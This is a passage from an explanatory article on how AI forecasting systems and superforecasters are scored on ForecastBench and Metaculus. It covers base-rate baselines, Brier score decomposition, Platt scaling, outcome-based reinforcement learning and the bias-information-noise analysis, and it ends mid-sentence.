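A second forecaster knows something about the cases. On 100 questions, this forecaster gives a 60% chance to 20 events, 12 of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other 80, 8 of which happen. The average score is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.12.

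| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against always 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0% | −56% |
| Always 20% | 0.16 | 36% | 0% |
| Knows something about the cases | 0.12 | 52% | 25% |

The second forecaster looks only moderately better than someone who knows just the base rate when both are scored against a constant 50% forecast. Scoring against the base rate instead gives the second forecaster a 25% improvement, all of which comes from telling more likely events from less likely ones.

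Published skill figures often measure improvement over always answering 50%, which is easier to beat than past frequencies. Bastani and colleagues wrote that the superforecasters captured 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 captured 60%. If past frequencies alone would have earned a Brier score of 0.16 on those questions, using them as the reference would lower the figures to 49% and 37%.

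For ranking forecasters who answered different questions, a difficulty-adjusted score works better than a skill score. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute tested several scoring methods on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Its difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, against 0.78 for a Brier skill score. That is a good reason for the leaderboard to use the adjusted score, but the adjusted score doesn't measure how much a forecaster improves on past frequencies.

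### Past frequencies against models and people

Under ForecastBench's original rules, Karger and colleagues substituted a naive forecast wherever a system failed to give one. They used the crowd's estimate for market questions and 50% for dataset questions. The crowd's estimate is a strong forecast, while 50% contains no information, so beating the naive forecast meant much less on dataset questions.

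People do much better than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A conference presentation of the 2024 round of ForecastBench (2025) reported scores on dataset questions of 0.118 for superforecasters and 0.153 for the public. On market questions the scores were 0.074 and 0.089. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored forecasts against the crowd's estimate, so a forecast close to the crowd's got a small error whatever happened later. The lower market scores therefore don't show that people are better at those questions.

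A fairer test of the dataset half gives the baseline some past frequencies to use. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) did this on 200 dataset questions from October and November 2025, part of the 400-question backtest mentioned earlier. For every question of the same type from the same data source, the baseline gave the same forecast, which was the base rate for that group. The table shows Brier Index scores, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Grok and Foresight answered only half of the questions, so the last column compares each system with the baseline on the questions it answered.

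| System | Dataset score | Margin over past frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies only | 58.3 | – |
| Murphy's agent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.7 | +4.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.4 | +4.7 |
| Cassi | 59.6 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Foresight-32B | 57.6 | −2.3 (not significant) |

Converted back to Brier scores, the baseline gets about 0.174 and Murphy's agent 0.139. Always answering 50% gets 0.25, so the baseline, which uses no language model, achieves 69% of the agent's improvement over that score. The same calculation gives 62% for Grok and 88% for Cassi. Past frequencies alone are therefore enough to get most of these systems' improvement on dataset questions.

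The models do beat past frequencies, but not all of their margin comes from reasoning. Murphy's agent made its forecasts after the events had happened, and a second model that audited its searches flagged 1.5% of the retained results as containing information from after the forecast date. Grok's forecasts came from the public leaderboard and predate the outcomes, so its margin is better evidence that a model can beat the frequencies. Murphy also found that telling the agent the base rate made almost no difference, because the agent found better data itself. It had tools for fetching the history of a share price or economic series. A baseline that used each series' own history would probably score higher than one that used a single rate per question type, which would narrow the gap to the agents.

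Searching for news seems to add little on these questions. Murphy reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, on which Gemini 3 Pro, answering once with no search or tools, scored 61.5 on dataset questions. Cassi's scaffold also scored 61.5, and the superforecasters scored 63.9. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, so they can't be compared with those in the table above.

### The dispute over dataset questions

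By July, seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute called this a significant development, but it considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because language models are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates.

Good Judgment agrees about the dataset questions and adds that nobody would ever have hired superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because weather models do that. An AI system that outperforms people on such questions, it argues, has not replaced them at anything. It also points out that the templates and data sources are now public, so developers can tune their systems to them. The company's earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, covers the reasons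 that superforecasters gave in one of the institute's surveys. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the experts or the public did, but many superforecasters added that weather, sports and financial questions reward access to data more than judgment.

The two organisations disagree mainly about the market questions, which make up the other half of the benchmark. Good Judgment considers some of these to be dataset questions in effect, including the sports and climate examples mentioned earlier and questions about casualties in a continuing war or the price of a commodity on a given date. Dominus supports the complaint in a different way, reporting that half of the market questions carry a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Many of those probably ask whether something unusual will happen soon, and a forecaster who assumes that nothing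 will change would do very well on them. So moving weight from dataset to market questions would not remove the advantage of simple rules.

Superforecasters beat the public on the dataset questions in 2024 and still led the models in April 2026, which weakens Good Judgment's case against those questions. If the questions rewarded only data access, the models should have been ahead well before then. The superforecasters were doing something with the numbers that the public wasn't, even if it was only checking more carefully which numbers applied. In April, Good Judgment itself cited the lead on these questions as evidence of superforecasters' skill.

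### Do the best bots compute base rates?

If base rates explain so much of the score, developers whose bots calculate them should do better. Metaculus (2026) found some support for this in the autumn 2025 survey of bot makers. Among prize winners, saying that the bot calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously correlated with the score at 0.38 (p = 0.032). Of the top 15 winners, 40% said they did this, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

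Those percentages come from very few bots. Metaculus counts 29 prize winners among the 39 developers who replied, so 40% of the top 15 is six bots and 7% of the other 14 is one. The survey also asked about many other habits, some of which would correlate with the score by chance.

The result did not recur in the next survey. In spring 2026, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.02 between explicit base rates and score across 41 bots. That survey measured performance differently and was not limited to winners, so it isn't an exact replication. It tested 33 features, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The replies also came from a minority of the field. Metaculus counted 173 bots in the tournament, 111 of them from outside developers, but only 48 respondents had a bot in it.

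Both results are hard to interpret because they rely on self-report. Developers decided what counted as "rigorous", and a developer who answered no may have been using a model that worked out base rates anyway. By 2026 that was probably common, which would hide a real benefit. The evidence for a related practice was slightly stronger. In autumn, 34% of the winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the non-winners did. In spring, checking similar questions or prediction markets had a correlation of 0.34 with the score, though this was also not significant after correction. The spring survey asked about the two together, so its result doesn't separate the benefit of finding a reference class in similar past questions from that of seeing a market price.

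### When one frequency is not enough

Forecasting questions often have no single obvious base rate, although calling a good forecast "only base rates" assumes that they do. The question about riots in the Philippines, for example, asks whether a 30-day period starting two months later will have more riots than the 30-day average of the past year. Riots tend to come in bursts, so one violent month can pull the average above nearly all the others. If eleven months have 2 riots each and one has 26, the average is 4 a month, and only one month in twelve is above it.

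Suppose that over five years, 15 of 60 such months were above the average, but 6 of the 10 that came three months after a burst were. Just after a burst, a forecaster could use either 25% or 60% as the base rate. The narrower class resembles the present case more closely, but it contains only ten months, so its standard error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for the wider class. If the true chance is 60%, answering 25% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.60 − 0.25)² = 0.12, more than three times the gap between Murphy's agent and the frequency baseline.

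People usually use reasoning to choose a good reference class, but a program could do it by testing each candidate class on thousands of past months in many countries and keeping the one that predicted better. Dataset questions suit this method because they come from fixed templates applied to long data series. Choosing a reference class is better evidence of reasoning when there are few similar past questions to test it on.

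Combining rates is harder than choosing between them. Suppose 20% of bills of a certain kind become law, but 50% of those with support from both parties do, and so do 50% of those that clear a committee. For a bill with both advantages, averaging the last two rates gives 50%, which is right if bills clear the committee only because both parties support them, since the second fact then adds nothing. If the two are independent signs of success, each multiplies the odds by four, from 1 to 4 to even. Together they raise the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A forecaster who has looked up all three rates therefore still has to work out how the two advantages are related.

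On 80 questions, Murphy tested a version of the agent that updated its probability with a formula. A language model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and the formula added up the resulting evidence. The best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, against 70.4 for the agent that read the evidence and revised its own probability. The formula worked best when it gave each piece of evidence about a third of its full weight, because search results repeat one another and adding them up in full counts the same fact several times. Part of the gap may come from the smaller model that rated the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much better the agent was at allowing for overlap.

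First-of-a-kind events have no reference class that clearly fits. After President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America in January 2025, Metaculus asked forecasters whether the website WorldAtlas would display the new name before July. Murphy's agent answered five times. In one run, its first search indicated that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time, and it forecast 5%. It then found the executive order, learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. Several more searches did not change that. Before submitting, it considered what it had learned earlier about the site's maps, which were fixed images that someone would have to edit by hand. It reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update and lowered its forecast to 28%. WorldAtlas did not display the new name before July.

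| Step | Lookup or inference |
|---|---|
| Finding how often attempts to rename places succeed | Lookup |
| Finding the executive order and the change to Google Maps | Lookup |
| Deciding that the order makes the old frequency a poor guide | Inference |
| Realising that a fixed map image will delay the change | Inference |
| Estimating how long such sites take to update | Lookup, if anyone has measured it |
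| Deciding how much the delay should outweigh the order | Inference |

The last drop, of 37 percentage points, came without any new information. It also relied on a base rate, but the agent switched the reference class from how often places get new names to how quickly websites replace old maps. Although the event itself had no precedent, much of the reasoning consisted of finding a part of the problem that had one.

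De Neufville writes in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that he used to believe hard-to-quantify judgment was central to forecasting. He now thinks that people often use judgment because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates. His example is an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment takes the opposite view, that machines are backward-looking by definition when data are sparse and conditions are changing. But human forecasters also learn from the past, and the agent in the WorldAtlas example did not stay with the first precedent it found.

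This work did not improve the agent's score on that question. Someone who stopped at the first search and answered 1% would have scored 0.0001, against 0.078 for the run that noticed the fixed maps and 0.32 for the average of the five runs (lower is better). On a question about Google Maps, the same 1% would have scored 0.98. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether a reference class was well chosen or lucky. That takes many unprecedented questions, which a benchmark built from templates does not supply.

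## Calibration, and what training on past questions improves

After reading the news and looking up past frequencies, a forecaster still has to choose a probability. Two forecasters can agree about which events are likely but score differently because one writes 95% where the other writes 80%. A short calculation can separate this difference from the ability to distinguish likely and unlikely events.

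### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy whose forecasting agent appeared earlier) showed that an average Brier score breaks down into three terms. To calculate them, put all the forecasts that gave the same probability into one group. Group k contains n_k of the N forecasts, f_k is the probability they gave, and o_k is the share of their events that happened. The share that happened overall is ō. Then:

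Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is miscalibration, the squared gap between the forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which grows as the groups' outcome rates move away from the overall rate. More discrimination is better because it lowers the score. The third is the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves, which no forecaster can change.

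Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same 20 events and agree on which ten are likely and which ten are unlikely. Eight of the likely events happen, and so do two of the unlikely ones. Anna gave each likely event 80% and each unlikely one 20%, while Ben gave them 95% and 5%.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.15² = 0.0225 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
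| Uncertainty of the outcomes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

Ben's discrimination equals Anna's because it depends only on how he sorted the events and what happened to them. His worse score comes entirely from overconfidence.

Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so analysts group similar ones into bins, and the three terms then add up only approximately. Papers often report a simpler figure, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins. Ben's expected calibration error is 0.15 and Anna's is 0.

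### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Ben could draw level with Anna without learning anything about the events. Someone would only have to notice that events he puts at 95% happen 80% of the time. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, makes this kind of correction automatically:

1. Collect the forecaster's past forecasts on questions that have since resolved.
2. Convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This turns 50% into 0, 80% into 1.39, 95% into 2.94 and 5% into −2.94.
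3. Find the two numbers a and b for which a × log-odds + b, converted back into a probability, fits the outcomes best.
4. Keep a and b fixed and apply them to new forecasts.

For Ben, a is 0.47 and b is 0. The curve moves his 95% to 80% and his 5% to 20%, and it would move a new forecast of 90% to about 74%. A value of a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them away. The number b shifts every forecast in the same direction, which helps a forecaster who expects too many things to happen. Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, so they tend to need a value of a above 1. The AIA Forecaster applies a correction of this kind as its last step.

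Metaculus applied Platt scaling, which adjusts forecasts using two fitted numbers, to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments. Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both highly significant gains. Bastani and colleagues estimated in autumn 2025 that the best models on ForecastBench were improving by 0.016 a year. The question sets differ and only the ForecastBench figure adjusts for difficulty, but Platt scaling seems to improve yes/no forecasts by roughly as much as a year of model development.

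Better calibration can change which forecaster scores best. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced a bot built on GPT-4o, whose raw forecasts on 177 backtested Metaculus questions scored 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the bot's score to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, but the crowd's forecasts were not corrected in the same way. Leaked information may also have helped the bot, since it did worse than the crowd, 0.195 to 0.141, in a rerun on 324 newer questions described in *AI forecasting bots incoming*.

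The lead of 0.0018 is also tiny for so few questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* includes a simulation in which even a perfectly calibrated crowd, answering 64 questions about AI, would score worse than 0.207 by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The bot and the crowd answered the same questions, which cancels some of that noise, but probably not enough to make such a small lead meaningful.

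Bot makers also use a cruder correction, capping forecasts at fixed upper and lower limits. Metaculus scores tournaments logarithmically, so one very confident mistake can cancel many good forecasts. Among the prize winners in its autumn 2025 survey, capping correlated more strongly with score than any other practice (0.48). Seven of the top 15 winners (47%) capped their forecasts, compared with four bots in the bottom half (29%), though these numbers are small.

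### What a rank gained this way shows

Platt scaling adjusts every 95% forecast in the same way, whether the forecaster relied on a signed treaty or a rumour. As long as a is positive, the corrected forecasts stay in the same order. A system that overtakes another through this correction alone has learned nothing more about the events. It ranks higher because its developers recorded its past errors and used them to adjust its forecasts.

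A model whose raw forecasts are well calibrated has a skill that an overconfident model lacks. Weighing evidence means deciding how far it should move a probability, so there is a good argument that Ben's 95% shows he weighed his evidence badly. After a correction, though, good calibration is no longer evidence of that skill, because Ben's corrected forecasts look the same as Anna's.

People who use the forecasts, such as an investor deciding how much to bet, need accurate probabilities and can ignore how the system arrived at them. A fairer comparison of reasoning would fit the same kind of calibration correction to every entrant, including the humans, before comparing scores. The remaining differences would come mostly from discrimination, the part of the score that bears on judgment.

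Some corrections improve discrimination as well as calibration. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports that a single curve for all questions can pull extreme forecasts towards 50% even when they were right, so its system uses a separate value of b for each source of questions. If events from one source rarely happen, a forecast of 50% might become 30% there and 60% elsewhere. Discrimination improves because questions that got the same forecast before can now get different ones. The improvement comes from the base rate of each source, without any closer look at the questions.

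### Training on outcomes

Platt scaling adjusts a model's forecasts after the model has made them. Developers can also train the model itself on questions that have resolved, usually about events after its training cutoff. The model writes several answers to each question, each with its reasoning and a probability, and a program scores them against the outcome. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which developers also use to improve models at mathematics and programming.

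*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a small model with 14 billion parameters. Several of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that generates training questions. The company later trained its model Foresight-32B with the method described in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenForecaster on open questions made from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model has to give both an answer and a confidence level.

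Mantic, a forecasting start-up, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and described the work in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. In *AlphaBet*, the most recent of these projects, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast.

| Trained model | Training questions | Reward | Forecasting result | Tests outside forecasting |
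|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning Rod's 14B model | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus about 100,000 generated | Brier score | 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions | None |
| Foresight-32B | 5,120 generated from news | Logarithmic score | 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions | None |
| OpenForecaster (8B) | About 52,000 open questions from news, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus | Accuracy plus a form of Brier score | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 open questions | Calibration and accuracy on general benchmarks |
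| Mantic's gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated yes/no questions | Brier score | 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's baseline score (higher is better) | None |
| AlphaBet (GLM-4.5-Air) | 1,028 Polymarket events, most at several dates | Brier score | 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events | None |

The rows use different questions and scales. Metaculus's baseline score gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. AlphaBet's questions can have many possible answers, and its Brier score runs from 0 to 2.

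These gains look large partly because the models started from a low level. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model behind Foresight-32B scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, about the same as always answering 50%. In Murphy's comparison, Foresight-32B did no better than past frequencies on ForecastBench's dataset questions. After training, the 14B model scored better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but well behind the market price (0.151). Part of its gain came from averaging seven answers.

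Mantic gives a baseline for its own result: answering 18.8% to every question, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3 points. That is nearly half of the trained model's 45.8. Training substantially widened the model's lead over this baseline, from 16.3 points to 23.5.

However, the model depended heavily on Mantic's research summaries and its tools for building probability distributions. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never matched the untrained version that had them. Mantic's test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions run to December 2025, so later news in the training material could have hinted at how the test events turned out. The post describes no safeguard against this. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem in both papers by making all their test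 forecasts after the training period.

Waiting for real outcomes removes the problem. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model searched for evidence on questions that were still open and learned from the results as they came in. Over eight days of training, its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved.

### How much of the gain is calibration

The published calibration errors give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement in Brier score came from better calibration. If the gap between stated probability and observed frequency were the same size in every bin, the miscalibration term of the Brier score would equal the square of the expected calibration error. For Foresight-32B on the Metaculus questions, that error fell from 0.2175 to 0.1042, so miscalibration fell by about 0.036. The Brier score improved by 0.068, so by this estimate roughly half of the gain came from better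 calibration. The same calculation gives 58% on the company's generated questions, but about 16% for the 14B model. Real gaps differ between bins, so these shares could be quite inaccurate.

A detail of the training method can also shift calibration a great deal. The usual algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues derive how this division changes the probability that training pushes the model towards. For a yes/no question with a Brier reward and many answers that lie close together, their formula sets the target odds to the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds.

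Suppose an event has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and the model correctly predicts 80%. The update pushes the forecast towards 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the forecast reaches 94%, the target becomes 64 to 1, or more than 98%, and the updates keep raising the forecast until it reaches certainty.

Turtel and colleagues had seen something like this in their 2025 experiments. With the usual algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron. When they dropped the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Penalizing such answers reduced the problem, and in the final large training run 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

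According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), extreme predictions are probably a sign that a model is not really searching and reasoning. But the division in the arithmetic above can also push a model to extremes, however well it reasons. Experiments by Ye and colleagues support this explanation. Models trained with and without the division picked the right answer about equally often, but those trained with it had worse Brier and logarithmic scores, mainly because they were worse calibrated.

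Ye and colleagues also tested whether their trained model forecasts better because it finds better evidence or because it uses evidence better. They saved the articles the model retrieved before and after training, then had both versions forecast from each collection without tools. The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
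|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The trained model, using articles it found itself, scores 0.074 better than the untrained model using its own. Better articles account for 0.016 of that. They also helped two models from other companies, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the trained model had not simply learned to find articles that suited only itself. The other 0.058 comes from how the trained model uses the same articles.

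More than half of that 0.058 may have little to do with reading, because the trained model is still 0.035 better when neither model is given articles. Without articles, the untrained model scores 0.801, which is worse than the 0.771 a forecaster gets on this benchmark by giving every option the same probability. The trained model scores 0.765, about the same as that forecaster. It had mostly learned not to be confident when it had no evidence. Subtracting this improvement leaves about 0.023, or a third of the whole gain, as the part most likely to come from weighing evidence better. The subtraction assumes that what the model learned about confidence helps equally with and without articles, which may not be true.

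### Whether the training carries over to other tests

Training on past questions is also a direct way to test the claim that forecasting scores measure general reasoning. If it improves a model on other reasoning tests too, that supports the claim. If it raises only forecasting scores, then those scores can rise without any gain in general reasoning.

Of the models in the table, only OpenForecaster has published results outside forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tested it without search on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions across many subjects). Training improved its calibration on all three, though none involves forecasting, so at least some of what it learned about stating confidence wasn't specific to future events. They also compare its accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but claim transfer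 only in calibration.

Better calibration is weaker evidence of general reasoning than it may seem. Suppose a small model answers 100 hard questions, gets 15 right, and gives 80% confidence every time. After training, it gets the same 15 right but gives 20% confidence every time. Its calibration error falls from 0.65 to 0.05, although it has learned no new facts and its confidence still doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples of how reasoning changed in training, the model likewise stays wrong but learns to hedge.

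*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* suggests using the improved calibration to reduce false answers, by substituting "I do not know" for any answer given with less than 10% confidence. That works well only if low confidence falls mostly on wrong answers, which is a matter of discrimination. An earlier conference version of the paper reported fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA after training, but a model could also hallucinate less by declining more questions of every kind. Something similar happened during development, when a version trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

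Training on one type of forecasting question did not always improve forecasts on another. Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 yes/no questions, 20,000 open questions, or an even mix of the two. On open questions, their version of the Brier score (higher is better, and stating no confidence scores 0) started at −0.009. It rose to 0.086 after training on open questions but only to 0.004 after training on yes/no questions. Training on open questions alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes/no questions. If the training had improved general reasoning about the future, it should have helped with both formats.

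The recipe also gave mixed results when Ye and colleagues applied it to another model, GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one forecasting benchmark and worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other, though the intervals overlap on both. They think the recipe helped less because it trains on articles that someone else has already collected. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4.

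Another of OpenForecaster's tests comes closer to measuring reasoning, although it still uses forecasts. It checks whether a model's probabilities for events up to 2028 are consistent with one another. For example, the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Chandak and colleagues say in their main text that violations fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in their appendix add up to decreases of only 15% and 4%. Consistency improved most on questions that join two events with "and". It got worse on negation, which checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Violations of that rule rose by 46% and 37%. A model with a better general grasp of probability should not have got worse at something so basic.

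The reward may explain why training can improve forecasts without improving reasoning. A model that predicts rain for a bad reason still gets a high score if it rains. Chandak and colleagues point out that on yes/no questions, wrong reasoning has about a 50% chance of leading to the right answer, and when it does, training reinforces that reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome. They add that nobody has tested OpenForecaster in expert tournaments or with real money.

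The choice of training questions matters too. *OpenForecaster*, a post by the model's developers summarising their work, notes that 81% of Prophet Arena's questions are about sport, and argues that a model trained on such questions would probably learn rules of thumb about sport instead of general forecasting. According to Metaculus, Foresight-32B later reached first place in Prophet Arena's live sports ranking, which is a success on live questions but covers only one subject.

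The evidence so far leans against treating a trained forecaster's score as a measure of general reasoning, although only one of the five projects tested for transfer. A better test would train two copies of a model for the same amount of time, one on forecasting questions and one on something unrelated, and compare them on unfamiliar problems that require weighing evidence. Chandak and colleagues hope that larger training runs will bring broader improvements, but their experiments don't show this yet.

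Forecasting scores may still be informative about the reasoning of models without such training. People can practise for an intelligence test and raise their scores without becoming more intelligent, and the test may still be informative about people who haven't practised. Mantic believes that the general models behind most tournament entries, such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, have had no explicit training in forecasting. If so, good scores from those models are better evidence of general ability than the same scores from a model trained to forecast. OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters, about one-fifteenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, but had a better Brier score on its developers' open questions. The developers do not claim that it reasons as well as the larger model on anything else.

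## Judgment: what is left when information, base rates and calibration are equal

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave language models ten news summaries and asked them to forecast, as of 3 December 2025, whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026. American officials reported progress and a few remaining disagreements. Vladimir Putin said that the fighting would stop only if Ukraine withdrew from territory it held, and his foreign minister called talk of a deal premature. Two forecasters who read the same summaries, know how often such talks succeed and are equally well calibrated still have to decide how much weight to give the American optimism. If one of them does this better over many questions, that forecaster has better judgment.

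Judgment is hard to measure on its own. Researchers can give everyone the same articles, as ForecastGym did, and correct calibration afterwards. But they can't equalise what a model absorbed in training, and choosing a base rate is itself partly a matter of judgment. In practice, judgment is the part of a score left after subtracting everything else they have measured, and that remainder also includes luck.

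### Bias, information and noise

The most developed attempt to break down this remainder comes from research on human forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting errors into the three parts in its title, usually shortened to BIN. It explains them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in the table follow from this example.

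| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Has a bias: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.1996 |
| Has noise: sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first one | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.25 |

The second and fourth forecasters give the same two answers equally often, but only the second forecaster's answers correlate with the outcome.

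For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that has yet to appear, into one number Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading Z of that number, and both follow normal distributions, with the variance of Z* set to 1. Then:

- bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*;
- information, written γ, is the covariance of Z with Z*, and runs from 0 (knows nothing) to 1 (knows everything);
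- noise, written δ, is the variance of Z that remains after subtracting γ.

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1 − γ is the variance of the evidence the forecaster hasn't seen. The method estimates the three quantities from two groups' forecasts on many questions, then calculates how much each contributes to the difference in the groups' Brier scores. The contributions depend on the order in which the quantities are changed, so the method averages over all six orders.

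The split depends on the assumption that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew that her readings were noisy would sensibly hedge, and her forecasts would look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information, γ²/(γ + δ) instead of γ. If γ and δ are both 0.4, her information would appear to be only 0.2.

### Why superforecasters did better

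Satopää and colleagues applied this to the American tournaments of 2011 to 2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each outcome. The table shows how much each part lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with and without training in probability | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained forecasters working in teams, against trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
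| Superforecasters, against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' estimated advantage, and information for less than a fifth. Earlier accounts had stressed the subtle clues that superforecasters noticed and other people missed. From these results, Satopää and colleagues concluded, "Discipline may matter more than creativity here."

Some of that result comes from how the superforecasters were selected. The organisers picked them for consistently low errors, so a noisy forecaster would have had trouble qualifying. The bias figure is also uncertain, with only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than the trained teams. The three parts add up to an improvement of about a third, but the actual scores fell by more than 40%, from 0.14 to 0.08.

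BIN doesn't quite isolate judgment either. Its information estimate combines finding a useful report with making better use of one that everybody has read. It also counts overconfidence as noise, whereas the usual Brier decomposition puts it under calibration. Noise does include one failure of judgment, reading the same evidence differently from one day to the next, but this is easy to reduce. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. A scaffold that averages a model's answers can therefore gain some of the superforecasters' advantage.

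### The same split for language models

The ceasefire question comes from the first of these sources to apply BIN to language models, which Satopää and Tetlock co-wrote with lead authors from Lightning Rod Labs. They trained five versions of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions, each version with a different scoring rule as the reward, and tested them on 965 other questions. Every version read the same news summaries for a given question, so a gain in information can't come from finding better news.

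Training on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. In both cases, lower bias accounted for around 60% of the estimated gain. The trained versions gave low probabilities much more often, which helps on a test where only 28.5% of the events happened. A model can learn to do that without reading any particular article more carefully.

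The rest of the gain differed between the two rewards. With the Brier reward, more information improved the score by 3.7% and less noise improved it by 0.4%. With the logarithmic reward, the figures were 1.3% and 2.6%. The 3.7% gain, about 0.007 on the Brier score, is the closest thing here to an improvement in judgment. Even this may include some general knowledge about which kinds of event tend to happen, which the model could have learned from thousands of training questions.

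Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each of these two rewards. The order of the two average Brier scores reversed, to 0.1651 for the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, so the difference between them was probably chance. However, forecasts still had more information under the Brier reward and less noise and bias under the logarithmic one. Two models can therefore tie on a leaderboard even though one uses evidence better and the other is steadier. The same could be true of AI systems that tie with superforecasters, but Turtel and colleagues left the comparison with people to future work.

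### Right answers and good reasons

Because a forecast can be right for a bad reason, *WorldReasoner*, a test from the University of Cambridge, tries to score the reasons as well as the answer. For each question:

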